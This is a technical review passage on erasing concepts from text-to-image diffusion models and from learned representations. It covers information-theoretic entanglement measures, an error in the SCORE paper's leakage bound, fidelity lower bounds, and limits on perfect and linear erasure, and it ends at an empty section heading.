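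For Stable Diffusion's numbered steps, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, give an equivalent of the squared form. They average κₜ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)‖² over the steps, with weights

κₜ = βₜT / [2(1 − βₜ)(1 − ᾱₜ)]

where ᾱₜ is the product of the factors 1 − βₛ for all steps s up to t. Guidance already requires both predictions, so the program can score an image against its own prompt while generating it. Scoring it against another concept takes one more run per step.

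To check these scores, the team generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts and, for each prompt, took the three with the lowest, middle and highest estimated information. Their order agreed fairly well with a score from a question-answering model (a rank correlation of 0.4) and better with one from a model trained on human preferences (0.68). This is evidence that the estimate can rank images of the same prompt, but not that the number of bits is right, which would matter for comparing "dog" with an artistic style.

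Testing the number itself requires data whose true information is known. In *MMG*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained denoisers on 40 synthetic problems of this kind, and their best version of the squared form succeeded on 39. But when they raised the true information to between 10 and 15 units, the squared form was consistently too low, and the difference of errors was more accurate. The squared form was too low because trained networks smooth their predictions, which brings the predictions with and without text closer together than the ideal ones would be. Even the largest problem had far fewer variables than an image, so good results on these problems only weakly support applying the method to Stable Diffusion.

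### Information that two words share

The split into unique, redundant and synergistic information in *DiffusionPID* can separate the evidence that "horse" and "donkey" have in common from the evidence that only one of them provides. For two phrases y₁ and y₂ and an image x, the paper defines the redundant, or shared, information as

shared = min[−log p(y₁), −log p(y₂)] − min[−log p(y₁|x), −log p(y₂|x)]

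The first term is the surprise of the more common phrase before the image is known, and the second is the surprise of the phrase that better fits the image. The information unique to y₁ is its pointwise information minus the shared part. The synergistic part is the two phrases' joint information minus the shared part and both unique parts.

The shared part is a natural candidate for measuring how entangled two concepts are. In a picture of a donkey, the words "horse" and "donkey" might both account for the legs, the mane and the field, while only "donkey" accounts for the long ears. If erasure stops the model from using what it learned about horses, the features the two words share seem most at risk.

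The experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because none of them involves erasing a concept. Given a prompt for a cat and an elephant, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced one animal with features of both, and the shared information was high in the fused region. A prompt for a pizza and a sandwich produced only one object, again with high shared information. The paper's dataset has 197 pairs of similar things from COCO's categories and 798 from the dictionary WordNet, but the results for these pairs are example images, not an average over all pairs.

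Shared information also reflects associations between things that don't look alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" shared 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". Such a measure might therefore capture both ways concepts are entangled with "horse", through resemblance (donkeys) and setting (racetracks).

One drawback is that the formula needs the probability of each phrase, p(y), which the paper takes from the language model BERT. As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose a picture of a donkey has 2 bits of pointwise information with "horse" and 5 bits with "donkey".

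| Surprise of "horse", −log₂ p(y₁) | Surprise of "donkey", −log₂ p(y₂) | Shared | Unique to "horse" | Unique to "donkey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 13 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 bits | 13 bits | 5 bits | −3 bits | 0 bits |

Both rows use the same picture and image model. Only the frequency of the word "horse" changes, yet the shared information more than doubles and the unique information of "horse" becomes negative. Comparisons between a common word like "dog" and an obscure painter's name would be especially sensitive to word frequency.

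### Models that use rectified flow

Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a method called rectified flow. Instead of predicting noise, the network predicts a velocity u, the direction in which to move a noisy image at time t so that it travels from pure noise at t = 0 to a finished picture at t = 1. Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *RFMI*, derive a formula for the mutual information in terms of these velocities:

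I(X;Y) = average of ∫₀¹ t/(1 − t) · u(xₜ|y) · [u(xₜ|y) − u(xₜ)] dt

The average is over prompts and their images. The factor t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, the finished image, so the procedure samples late times more often and caps the factor near that point. On the same 40 synthetic problems, RFMI did at least as well as four older neural estimators.

The paper also applies the formula to one prompt at a time, where it can fail. Averaged over all prompts, the product in the formula equals the squared difference ‖u(xₜ|y) − u(xₜ)‖², because the velocities with text average out to the velocity without it. The two need not be equal for a single prompt. Suppose again that each image is one number, that all images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and that the images for one prompt have mean 0 and variance 1. The true divergence between the two distributions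 is 0.32 nats. The squared difference gives this value, but the product gives −0.19, which is impossible because a divergence can't be negative. The squared difference would therefore be safer for scoring individual concepts on images from their own prompts.

Wang and Franzese's team warns that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information, because errors in the learned velocities can make it too high or too low. They consider this an advantage, since estimators that guarantee a lower bound have severe difficulties when the information is high. Kong and colleagues give the same warning for noise-predicting models. An estimate of 0.1 bits therefore doesn't guarantee that the true value is small, or even above zero.

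### Using a classifier

The classifier route needs only images. A researcher generates equal numbers of them from prompts that mention the target (C = 1) and prompts that don't (C = 0), and trains a classifier to guess C from the image X. Let e* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. The uncertainty about C before seeing the image is 1 bit, so

I(C;X) = 1 − H(C|X)

and e* limits the remaining uncertainty H(C|X) from both sides.

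For each image x, let m(x) be the probability of the less likely answer. The best classifier always gives the more likely answer and is wrong with probability m(x), so e* is the average of m(x). The remaining uncertainty is the average of h(m(x)), where h is the binary entropy. The graph of h is an arch that rises from 0 at m = 0 to 1 at m = ½. Because it curves downwards, the average of h(m) cannot exceed h of the average, which gives H(C|X) ≤ h(e*). The arch also lies on or above the straight line 2m that joins those two points, which gives H(C|X) ≥ 2e*. Together,

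1 − h(e*) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2e* bits

If the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, then h(0.4) = 0.971, and the information is between 0.029 and 0.2 bits. The lower value occurs if every image is equally ambiguous, with a 60% chance of one answer and a 40% chance of the other. The upper value occurs if a fifth of the images determine the answer completely and the rest contain no information about it. The second case is far more useful to someone looking for traces of the concept, but the error rate is the same in both.

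I(C;X) is the dependence that SCORE tries to remove, not the entanglement E(c). But a classifier can also estimate the average pointwise information of unrelated images. For this, it should learn to separate images made for the prompt "horse" from an equal number made without text. If an ideal classifier gives the first answer a probability D(x), then

log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log [p(x|c) / p(x)]

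and averaging this over the unrelated images gives the score. This approach works for any image generator, including one that doesn't reveal its internal predictions.

### SCORE's leakage bound is the wrong way round

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also relates information to the classifier's error, but its published bound is different:

I(C;X) ≤ log [1 / (1 − 2e*)]

For equal numbers of images with C = 1 and C = 0, the values in bits are:

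| Lowest error e* | Correct lower bound | Correct upper bound | SCORE's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.2 | 2.322 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

SCORE's upper bound on leakage is zero when the classifier is perfect, even though such a classifier extracts the full bit. At chance, where the images carry no information, the bound is infinite. At an error rate of 10%, the bound is 0.322 bits, which is false because the true information is at least 0.531 bits.

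The mistake is a reversed inequality. The proof correctly uses Fano's inequality, H(C|X) ≤ h(e*). Since I(C;X) = 1 − H(C|X), this implies that I(C;X) is at least 1 − h(e*), but the proof has "at most". The next step also drops a log 2 term. The paper's verbal conclusion, that leakage vanishes as the best classifier approaches chance, is still true, because the correct upper bound, 1 − 2e*, goes to zero in that limit.

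### Imperfect networks and the choice of prompts

Nobody knows e* for real images. A trained classifier's error rate e is at least as high, so 1 − h(e) is still a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error. The upper bound 1 − 2e is not valid, because a better classifier might use features that this one missed. For example, a classifier that used only average brightness could perform at chance even if half the images showed horses, and 1 − 2e would then be zero.

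The SCORE paper claims that an observed error near 50% implies negligible leakage, arguing that the observed error approaches e* as the number of images grows. But the theory it relies on compares a classifier's error on its sample with its error on new images. It doesn't show how far the classifier is from the best possible one, and more images can't remove that difference if the classifier is too simple.

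Guidance causes a further problem for the denoising route, because images generated with a guidance strength of 7.5 don't follow the distribution p(x|y) that the network's ordinary predictions describe. Using the guided prediction in the squared form doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the difference by 7.5 and therefore the score by about 56. The RFMI paper reports better results with guided predictions, but it used them to select well-matched images, for which the scale of the score matters less.

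Both methods also depend on which prompts count as unrelated. If 2% of the prompts in the first section's racetrack table were set at a racetrack, instead of 20%, q would fall from 20% to about 4% and h(q) from 0.722 to 0.254 bits, even though the model would be the same. A classifier can also learn to recognise grass instead of horses if the prompts that mention horses are mostly set in fields and the others in kitchens. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the target word would reduce this problem, but they would no longer represent what people ordinarily request.

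Nobody appears to have published E(c) for a list of concepts under any of the definitions in the last section. The closest thing is a list of overlap coefficients κ from Wang and colleagues, who compared thirteen erasure methods. Each coefficient is the share of a concept's activations that lie close to those of its neighbours, not an amount of information in bits. The team estimates κ at 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The list contains no artistic styles.

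## Does information entanglement force a loss of fidelity?

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which introduces SCORE, makes two general claims about L_fid, the fidelity loss from erasure. To calculate L_fid, the paper measures the FID between the erased model's images and the original model's images for each unrelated prompt, then averages the results.

The trade-off claim is that every erasure method satisfies

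L_fid + α · I(C;X) ≥ β

Here C records whether the prompt contains the target concept, X is the image, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the model's capacity. The entanglement claim is that

L_fid ≥ f(E(c))

for some increasing function f. According to the paper, this explains why "dog" is harder to erase cleanly than a niche style.

Neither claim holds as stated, but a similar result holds if erasure means that the concept is absent from the images, and if a different distance replaces FID.

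### What the proofs leave out

The paper supports each claim with a short sketch. For the trade-off claim, it argues that a diffusion model has limited capacity, so the weights that handle prompts about dogs also handle other prompts. Bringing I(C;X) to zero requires changing those weights, which also changes the images generated from other prompts.

This makes side effects plausible but doesn't prove that they are unavoidable. Some setting of a network's hundreds of millions of weights might change one group of outputs and leave the rest alone. The sketch also gives no values for α and β and no way to calculate them. Without values, the claim is only that no method can bring L_fid and I(C;X) arbitrarily close to zero at the same time.

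As evidence, the paper cites an experiment in which the researchers removed parts of SCORE's training. Without the part that holds the model to its original behaviour on neutral prompts, FID rose from 14.3 to 20.4. But this shows only that one method does worse without a safeguard. The same experiment suggests that a concept can be erased with little loss of fidelity. Without the adversarial part, the concept detector's accuracy was 8.1% and FID was 14.0. The full method cut the accuracy to 0.4% and raised FID by only 0.3.

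The sketch for the entanglement claim has more gaps. The reasoning is that if a concept is entangled with other content, removing I(C;X) also reduces I(C;X¬c), which distorts neutral images and so raises L_fid. But f could be almost anything. Since C is a yes-or-no variable, E(c) can't exceed one bit, so f(E) = E − 1 is increasing but never positive. FID is never negative, so the inequality holds for this f whatever the method does. A useful f would have to be positive for entangled concepts. Even then, E(c) as literally defined is zero for every concept, so the claim would give every concept the same minimum L_fid.

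The last step, from distorted images to a positive FID, can also fail. FID is a distance between Gaussian distributions, so differences beyond the means and covariances don't affect it (Wu, 2026, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*). In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) plot five clearly different distributions, including a uniform one and one with two peaks, and the FID between any two of them is zero.

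FID can be zero even when two collections of images have no feature values in common. Suppose each image has a single feature. Before erasure, half the images have the value −1 and half have +1. Afterwards, one in eight has −2, one in eight has +2 and the rest have 0. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so FID is zero. This couldn't happen if the features were normally distributed, but real features aren't. Luzi and colleagues tested Inception's features on 50,000 photographs, and all 2,048 features failed a test for a normal distribution.

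Measuring L_fid would also take a lot of computation, because it requires a separate FID for every prompt, and Luzi and colleagues use 50,000 images per collection for a reliable score. The SCORE paper reports one FID per method, which is not the quantity in its theorems.

### A wrapper that satisfies both goals

A simple counterexample refutes the trade-off claim. A small program placed in front of the model checks whether each prompt mentions the target. It replaces prompts that do with random unrelated ones and passes the rest on unchanged.

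Every unrelated prompt then produces the same images as before, so L_fid = 0. A prompt that names the target produces the same distribution of images as a random unrelated prompt, so P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0) and I(C;X) = 0. The sum is zero, below any positive β. The wrapper is also a counterexample to the entanglement claim for any f that is positive for some concept, because L_fid stays at zero however entangled the concept is.

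The claim covers any erasure method, so it covers the wrapper even if the wrapper leaves the model's knowledge intact. Some published erasure methods also work by rewriting prompts. A narrower claim about changes to the existing weights of a fixed network might be true, but its proof would have to use facts about that network, and the sketch uses none.

The wrapper is still a bad way to erase dogs, because someone who types "dog" may get a kitchen, and a prompt about a leash still produces a dog. Neither of SCORE's two quantities captures these problems, since L_fid excludes prompts that name the target and I(C;X) does not count dogs that nobody requested.

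### A lower bound that does hold

If the target must be absent even when nobody requests it, some images from unrelated prompts have to change. The short derivation below shows how many. It uses only a standard distance between distributions and is not from the SCORE paper.

Let P be the distribution of images from unrelated prompts before erasure and P′ the distribution afterwards. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

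TV(P, P′) = max over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|

An event here is any property an image can have, such as showing a horse. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no images in common. It also equals the smallest share of images that must be replaced to turn one distribution into the other.

Now let A be the event that the image shows the target. Its probability is q before erasure, the spontaneous rate, and at most r afterwards, the residual rate. Therefore

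TV(P, P′) ≥ q − r

This argument doesn't depend on the network, its capacity or the training method. The wrapper isn't a counterexample, because it leaves unrequested dogs in place and so never achieves a low r.

The bound applies directly to Wang and colleagues' indirect prompts. ESD cut the share of images with horses from 75.5% to 33.5%, and STEREO cut it to 7.5%, so the distributions must have moved by at least 0.42 and 0.68, respectively. Classifier mistakes don't invalidate these figures, because the bound holds for any event, including "the classifier labels the image as containing a horse", but the figures still have some sampling error.

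Treating prompts separately can give a stronger bound, because the limit r applies to each prompt. In the invented racetrack table, horses appear in 90% of racetrack images and 2.5% of the others, or 20% overall. For r = 5%, the overall bound is 0.15. But the racetrack prompts, a fifth of the total, must each change by at least 0.85, so the average change per prompt is at least 0.17.

To connect the bound with entanglement, take the version of E(c) based on whether the target is visible, which equals the binary entropy h(q). If q is at most one half, E(c) determines q, and for perfect erasure (r = 0) the bound becomes

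TV(P, P′) ≥ h⁻¹(E(c))

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of binary entropy on the range from 0 to ½. For example, an entanglement of 0.469 bits corresponds to q = 0.1, so the distance must be at least 0.1. This gives the entanglement claim a definite f, which starts at zero and increases.

The inequality still holds when q is above one half, but it becomes weak. For the indirect prompts that produced cats 96% of the time, the formula gives a minimum change of 0.04, while the actual minimum is 0.96.

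### Which images should replace the horses?

The general lower bound on this distance cannot be raised, because a simple procedure attains it. The procedure generates images from the same prompt, discarding any that contain the target, until it gets one without it. If horses appeared in 20% of images, that 20% shifts to horse-free images, so the distance is exactly 0.2. Keeping enough horse images to leave a share r gives a distance of exactly q − r.

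The procedure needs a perfect detector and can be slow. A prompt that produces horses 75.5% of the time takes about four attempts per image on average, and one that produces cats 96% of the time takes 25. The procedure never finishes if the prompt always produces the target.

Many other procedures attain the bound, including some very bad ones. Replacing every horse image with the same photograph of a cactus also gives a distance of q, because total variation measures how much probability moves, not whether the replacements suit the prompt.

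The Kullback–Leibler divergence does distinguish between them. KL(P′‖P) is infinite for the repeated cactus photograph, because the original model had essentially no chance of producing that exact picture so often. For discarding, it is −log₂(1 − q), or 0.32 bits for q = 0.2, and no distribution without the target has a lower value. Discarding reaches this minimum because it raises the probability of every remaining image by the same factor.

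TILDE, the method that George and colleagues propose, builds on this idea. They score each image x with a "forget energy" E(x), which is higher the more strongly the image shows the target. Among all distributions whose average energy is below a chosen limit, they seek the one with the smallest average divergence from the original model. The solution is

p*(x|y) = p(x|y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

where y is the prompt, β sets the strength of the erasure, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to one. (This β has nothing to do with SCORE's.) If E is 1 for images with the target and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the weight of every target image by exp(−β). A very large β is then equivalent to discarding them.

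The limit applies to the average over prompts, so with a moderate β the model can still produce the concept often on some prompts. A low average therefore does not guarantee a low residual rate r. With β = 3, a prompt that produced horses 20% of the time would produce them 1.2% of the time, but one that produced them 95% of the time would still produce them 49% of the time.

George and colleagues fine-tune a small set of added parameters to reach this distribution without generating and discarding images. They give each noisy intermediate image a weight that represents how much acceptable probability can still be reached from it, and train each denoising step to favour images with larger weights. They prove that the finished images follow p* exactly if the ratio of the new step probability to the old one always equals the ratio of these weights. When the ratios are multiplied over all the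 steps, everything cancels except the weights at the start and the end.

The theorem assumes that the starting weight is the same for every sample of pure noise. With a yes-or-no energy, this means no starting noise is more likely than another to lead to a horse, which is doubtful with only 50 steps. In addition, training compares the slopes of the log probabilities, and matching slopes doesn't ensure that the ratios match. George and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that a training loss of zero would guarantee the right distribution.

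### Is the change damage?

Calling q − r a loss of fidelity assumes the original model is the right standard. If the standard were a model that had never learned what a horse is, removing a horse from a picture of a racetrack could count as no loss.

Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, use that second standard. They treat the original model's distribution as a mixture,

p = (1 − γ) · p_r + γ · p_f

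where p_r is the distribution of the material to keep, p_f is the distribution of the material to forget, and γ is the share to forget. The goal is to recover p_r.

Subtracting p_r from both sides gives p − p_r = γ(p_f − p_r), so the distance between the original model and the ideal one is at most γ. If the images to forget are exactly those that show horses, then γ = q, the distance is q, and p_r is the distribution that remains after discarding those images. A perfectly erased model would therefore be at distance q from the original model and distance zero from the model that never learned the concept.

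The two standards differ when the forgotten material also includes images without horses. For example, if a developer deleted all photographs of racetracks, the reference model would draw racetracks badly, and damage to racetracks would count as correct behaviour under a comparison with that model.

To approximate p_r, Block and colleagues train a classifier to recognise material that should stay, then multiply the original model's probabilities by the classifier's output. Let δ be the classifier's excess risk, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds the lowest possible. They prove that the resulting distribution p̂ satisfies

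KL(p_r‖p̂) ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

If p_r contains no horses, this also limits the share of horses left in p̂ to 1 − exp(−δ/(1 − γ)), which is 1.2% for γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01 nats.

They also measure a "forget error", the average difference between the densities p̂ and p_r over the forgotten material. This error can grow in proportion to the peak of p_f, so it can be large even with a good classifier. In the example they use to prove this, the total probability left on forgotten material doesn't depend on the peak. The peak still matters because it concentrates that probability in a small region, such as a memorised passage, which the right question might bring out.

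The proposed remedy flattens the original distribution before applying the classifier, by raising its probabilities to the power 1/T, with T above 1. The peak density in the bound on forget error is then also raised to the power 1/T. But flattening also distorts the retained material, even with a perfect classifier.

Block and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors. They compared the resulting model with one retrained without 5% or 10% of the authors. A statistical test for a difference between the two gave average p-values of 0.914 and 0.671, higher than for any of the ten rival methods. On material to be kept, the wording of the answers changed little, and a score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.948 to 0.90. However, the underlying distribution changed a great deal, as the probability of the correct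 answers about retained authors fell from 0.991 to about 0.42.

The p-values are also weaker evidence than they look. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a different method, meant to make a model forget 1% of the data. The p-value was about 10⁻⁵ with paraphrased answers and 10⁻³¹ with the original ones. In one example, the model still repeated the supposedly forgotten answers word for word.

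Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the erased model and one that never saw the forgotten data. They estimate it from denoising errors. For images, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures in 50 artistic styles, erased one of three styles, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned without those three. Lower scores mean greater similarity to that reference:

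| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reference model, different random seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Original model, nothing erased | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| After ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| After EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

Erasure made the models less like the reference than before, even though a classifier judged at least 98% of these erasures successful. When asked for Van Gogh, the reference models drew in a consistent but wrong style, while the erased models drew in no particular style. Cho and colleagues designed FADE mainly for forgotten material, so the scores probably reflect what a model draws in place of Van Gogh more than any damage to images from unrelated prompts.

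George and colleagues report scores against both standards, and the rankings differ sharply. EDiff had the best FID relative to the original model, 6.8, but a FADE of 287. Scissorhands had a very poor FID of 171.3, but its FADE of 150 was the third best of eleven. TILDE had the best FADE, 130, and the fifth-best FID, 9.6.

TILDE's FADE of 130 is still higher than the average of 93 for Cho and colleagues' unerased models. The comparison is rough because George and colleagues left out only one style when training each reference. But both studies used the same dataset and the same three styles, so even the best method may have ended up further from the reference than a model with nothing erased.

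### Donkeys contain no horses

Neither standard explains why erasing horses should damage donkeys. If a prompt for a donkey never produces a horse, then q = 0 for that prompt and the lower bound is zero, so discarding horse images would leave the prompt's output unchanged. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment, both ESD and STEREO damaged the neighbours of "horse".

TILDE shows a similar gap between the ideal distribution and the trained model. For four objects, it removed the target in 97% of tests, but accuracy was 72% on related concepts, compared with 86% on general ones.

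Part of this gap may come from the detector. TILDE's energy is based on an image's CLIP similarity to the target's name, and TILDE penalizes only images above a threshold. George and colleagues recommend a threshold that 90–95% of harmless images fall below, so TILDE still penalizes the other 5–10%. These are the harmless images that CLIP places closest to the target, and for "horse" they could well include donkeys. When the researchers removed the threshold while erasing Pikachu, accuracy on related concepts fell to 8%.

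A better detector would reduce that problem, but harmless images below the threshold can also change, because fine-tuning alters weights that help produce them. How much donkey images degrade this way depends on how much the model uses the same internal features for donkeys and horses. We can't determine that overlap by counting horses in the images.

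## What limits have been proved for erasing a concept from representations?

A neural network represents a picture or a text as a vector, a list of numbers called a representation. The features that horses and donkeys share are encoded in these vectors. A separate line of research erases concepts from the vectors directly. For example, a company that screens job applications might want to remove the applicant's gender from the vectors and keep everything else. This problem is simpler than changing an image generator, and some of its limits are exact.

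### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Let X be the original vector, A the concept and Z the vector after erasure. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much of X can survive in Z if Z carries no information about A. They make three main assumptions:

- X, Z and A each have finitely many possible values, and X has more than A.
- The concept's groups are disjoint, so no vector belongs to two of them and X determines A.
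- The transformation takes only X as its input, although it may also use chance.

Erasure is perfect if I(Z;A) = 0. The amount that survives is I(Z;X), and the limit is

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

For the proof, split the information that Z carries about X and A together in two ways:

I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X)

The first term, I(Z;A), is zero because erasure is perfect. The last, I(Z;A|X), is zero because Z depends only on X and chance, so once X is known, Z adds nothing about A. That leaves I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A), which cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

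The vector carries H(X) bits before erasure, so erasure removes at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits. When X determines A, this lower bound equals H(A), which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no concept.

Suppose there are eight equally likely items, numbered 0 to 7. Items 0 to 3 are dogs and items 4 to 7 are kitchens. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(X|A) is 2 bits. Replacing each number with its remainder after division by 4 turns 0 and 4 into 0, 1 and 5 into 1, and so on. Each remainder is equally likely to come from a dog or a kitchen, so it carries no information about the group. It still carries 2 bits about the item, the most the bound allows.

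### Partial erasure

Keeping more than H(X|A) means accepting a leak, I(Z;A) > 0. Let L(u) be the smallest leak possible when at least u bits survive. Chowdhury's team takes the following limits from Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*:

max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ L(u) ≤ u · I(X;A) / H(X)

On a graph of leak against retained information, the two limits form a funnel. The lower limit follows from the same identity, I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A), because the last term is at most H(X|A). The upper limit is the leak from a crude method that releases the whole vector in a fraction u/H(X) of cases and a blank in the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues mistakenly describe this upper limit as the minimum leak.

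In the eight-item example, any method that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits. The crude method leaks 0.83 bits. A better method always releases the remainder and also releases the group half the time, so it keeps 2 + 0.5 bits and leaks exactly 0.5. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) proves that the lower limit can always be reached when X determines A.

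### How to reach the bound

Dividing by 4 worked because the two groups had the same number of items with the same probabilities. In an example from the slides of Chowdhury's team, three groups each have four items with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in different orders. The erasure function gives items with equal probabilities the same value of Z, so Z has the same distribution in all three groups. Z and the group together still identify the item.

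If the probabilities don't match, the method chooses a common distribution Q for Z and decides, for each group, how to spread its items over the values of Z. Such a plan is called a coupling, a joint distribution of items and values of Z that agrees with both the group's distribution P and with Q. The information that survives within the group is

H(P) + H(Q) − H(coupling)

so the best coupling for a given Q is the one with the lowest entropy. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits. For Q, the team tries each group's own distribution and also runs an automated search.

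According to Chowdhury and colleagues, groups with unequal distributions cannot reach the bound H(X|A). This is true if each item must always go to the same value of Z, but not if the choice can be random. For example, take two equally common groups, one with two equally likely items (a₁ and a₂) and one with three (b₁, b₂ and b₃):

| Value of Z | Probability | Item, if the group is a | Item, if the group is b |
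|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | 1/6 | a₁ | b₂ |
| 3 | 1/6 | a₂ | b₂ |
| 4 | 1/3 | a₂ | b₃ |

For item a₁, the transformation sets Z = 1 with probability 2/3 and Z = 2 otherwise. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so it carries no information about the group. Z and the group together identify the item, so Z keeps all 1.29 bits of H(X|A). Using either group's own distribution as Q would keep at most 1.13 bits. Zamani and colleagues proved that such a construction exists whenever X determines A.

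### Overlapping groups

Real groups often overlap, so the vector doesn't determine whether the concept applies. The bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume the groups are disjoint, but getting close to it may be impossible.

Suppose there are only two equally likely items, and the concept applies to the first 60% of the time and to the second 40%. Then the vector contains only 0.029 bits of information about the concept, I(X;A), so the bound would allow 0.971 of the original 1 bit to survive. But any Z that makes the first item more likely also makes the concept more likely, so perfect erasure must destroy the whole bit.

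With more items, some information can always be kept. Erasing a yes-or-no concept never has to remove more than one bit of information about the item, even if the groups overlap. The items can always be divided into pairs and single items so that the concept is equally common in each, with chance deciding the assignment of an item that belongs to several pairs. Releasing only the assigned pair or single item leaves at most one bit of uncertainty about the original item.

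### The cost to a related concept

A limit of one bit on the total loss says little about any particular thing that a developer wants to keep. But the argument behind the bound also works for a single kept concept W, such as the setting of a picture. If Z is independent of A, then

I(Z;W) ≤ I(Z;W|A) ≤ H(W|A) = H(W) − I(W;A)

So the most that Z can retain about W falls by the mutual information between W and the erased concept, which means that entanglement in this sense does force a loss in representations. In the racetrack table from the first section, the setting has an entropy of 0.722 bits and shares 0.493 bits with the presence of a horse. Perfect erasure of "horse" can leave at most 0.229 bits about whether the setting is a racetrack.

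A simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows how this loss grows. Each vector contained three hidden numbers and a concept with four equally common values. The researchers gradually made the concept depend more on the first number, from being independent of it to recording which quarter of the distribution it fell in. Erasure succeeded in every run, with a classifier guessing the concept at close to the chance rate of 25%. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly predictable from Z, but the first became steadily harder to predict. The bound on the total loss stayed the same because H(A) was 2 bits in every run.

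In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a further restriction on related concepts. If W and A are associated yes-or-no concepts, and a vector Z is independent of A but still informative about W, then Z must carry information about A among items with the same value of W. For example, a vector that is informative about racetracks (W) but not about horses (A) overall must be informative about horses once we know whether a racetrack is present.

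### Linear erasure

Linear erasure has a weaker goal, which is to stop only linear classifiers from detecting the concept. As He and colleagues explain, Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that this happens exactly when the groups have the same average vector:

E[Z | A = 1] = E[Z | A = 0]

Belrose's method, LEACE, achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors of any affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift). If μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix, assumed invertible, then

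Z = X − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (X − μ)

The factor Σ^−½ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction.

Independence is a stronger condition than equal averages. For example, if one group consists of the numbers −1 and +1 and the other only of 0, both averages are zero, but a number's absolute value determines its group.

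Even this weaker goal can damage a related concept. In 19,237 chest X-rays studied by He's team, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. Suppose a linear model scores each X-ray for a collapsed lung. Under the researchers' simplified assumptions, including normally distributed scores, erasing the tube concept shrinks the score gap between patients with both a tube and a collapsed lung and patients with neither to 1 − (0.88 − 0.11) = 23% of its original size.

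### How close do real methods come?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their erasure functions on artificial three-dimensional vectors in two groups, with 10,000 samples from each. When the groups' distributions matched, the functions reached the bound with no measurable leak. When the distributions differed, the functions still didn't leak, but they preserved less information. The example with five items suggests that a better choice of Q could preserve some of the lost information. LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, leaked little but lost much more information.

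The team also erased religion from vectors of 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI model had computed from online comments. Their functions leaked less information about religion than rival methods did, and preserved the original vectors about as well as the nonlinear methods. But the team had to estimate each group's distribution from a limited sample, so the guarantee of perfect erasure did not apply.

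More recent work states both goals together. In the notation used here, *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) requires

I(Z;A) = 0 and H(X|Z,A) = 0

The second condition means that Z and the concept A together determine the original vector X. To handle continuous vectors, MUtE gives each group its own smooth, reversible map onto a shared distribution. A classifier first predicts the group from the vector, and when the groups overlap, its errors make exact erasure impossible. Simai and colleagues pursue the same two goals by training one network to produce Z and another to reconstruct X from Z and A.

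Both papers erased gender from vectors of short biographies, then tested whether a classifier could still identify the person's profession from 28 options. In Saillenfest's test, accuracy was 80.0% before erasure and fell to 70.2% with MUtE, 55.4% with FaRM and 51.2% with KRaM. The other paper compared methods at the point where a classifier could guess gender about 56% of the time. Profession accuracy was then about 74% with Simai's method, and about 56% and 61% with two versions of another method, Obliviator. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are associated in these biographies. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a smaller loss of useful information with vectors from more capable models, which separate concepts better.

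### Retained information is not retained appearance

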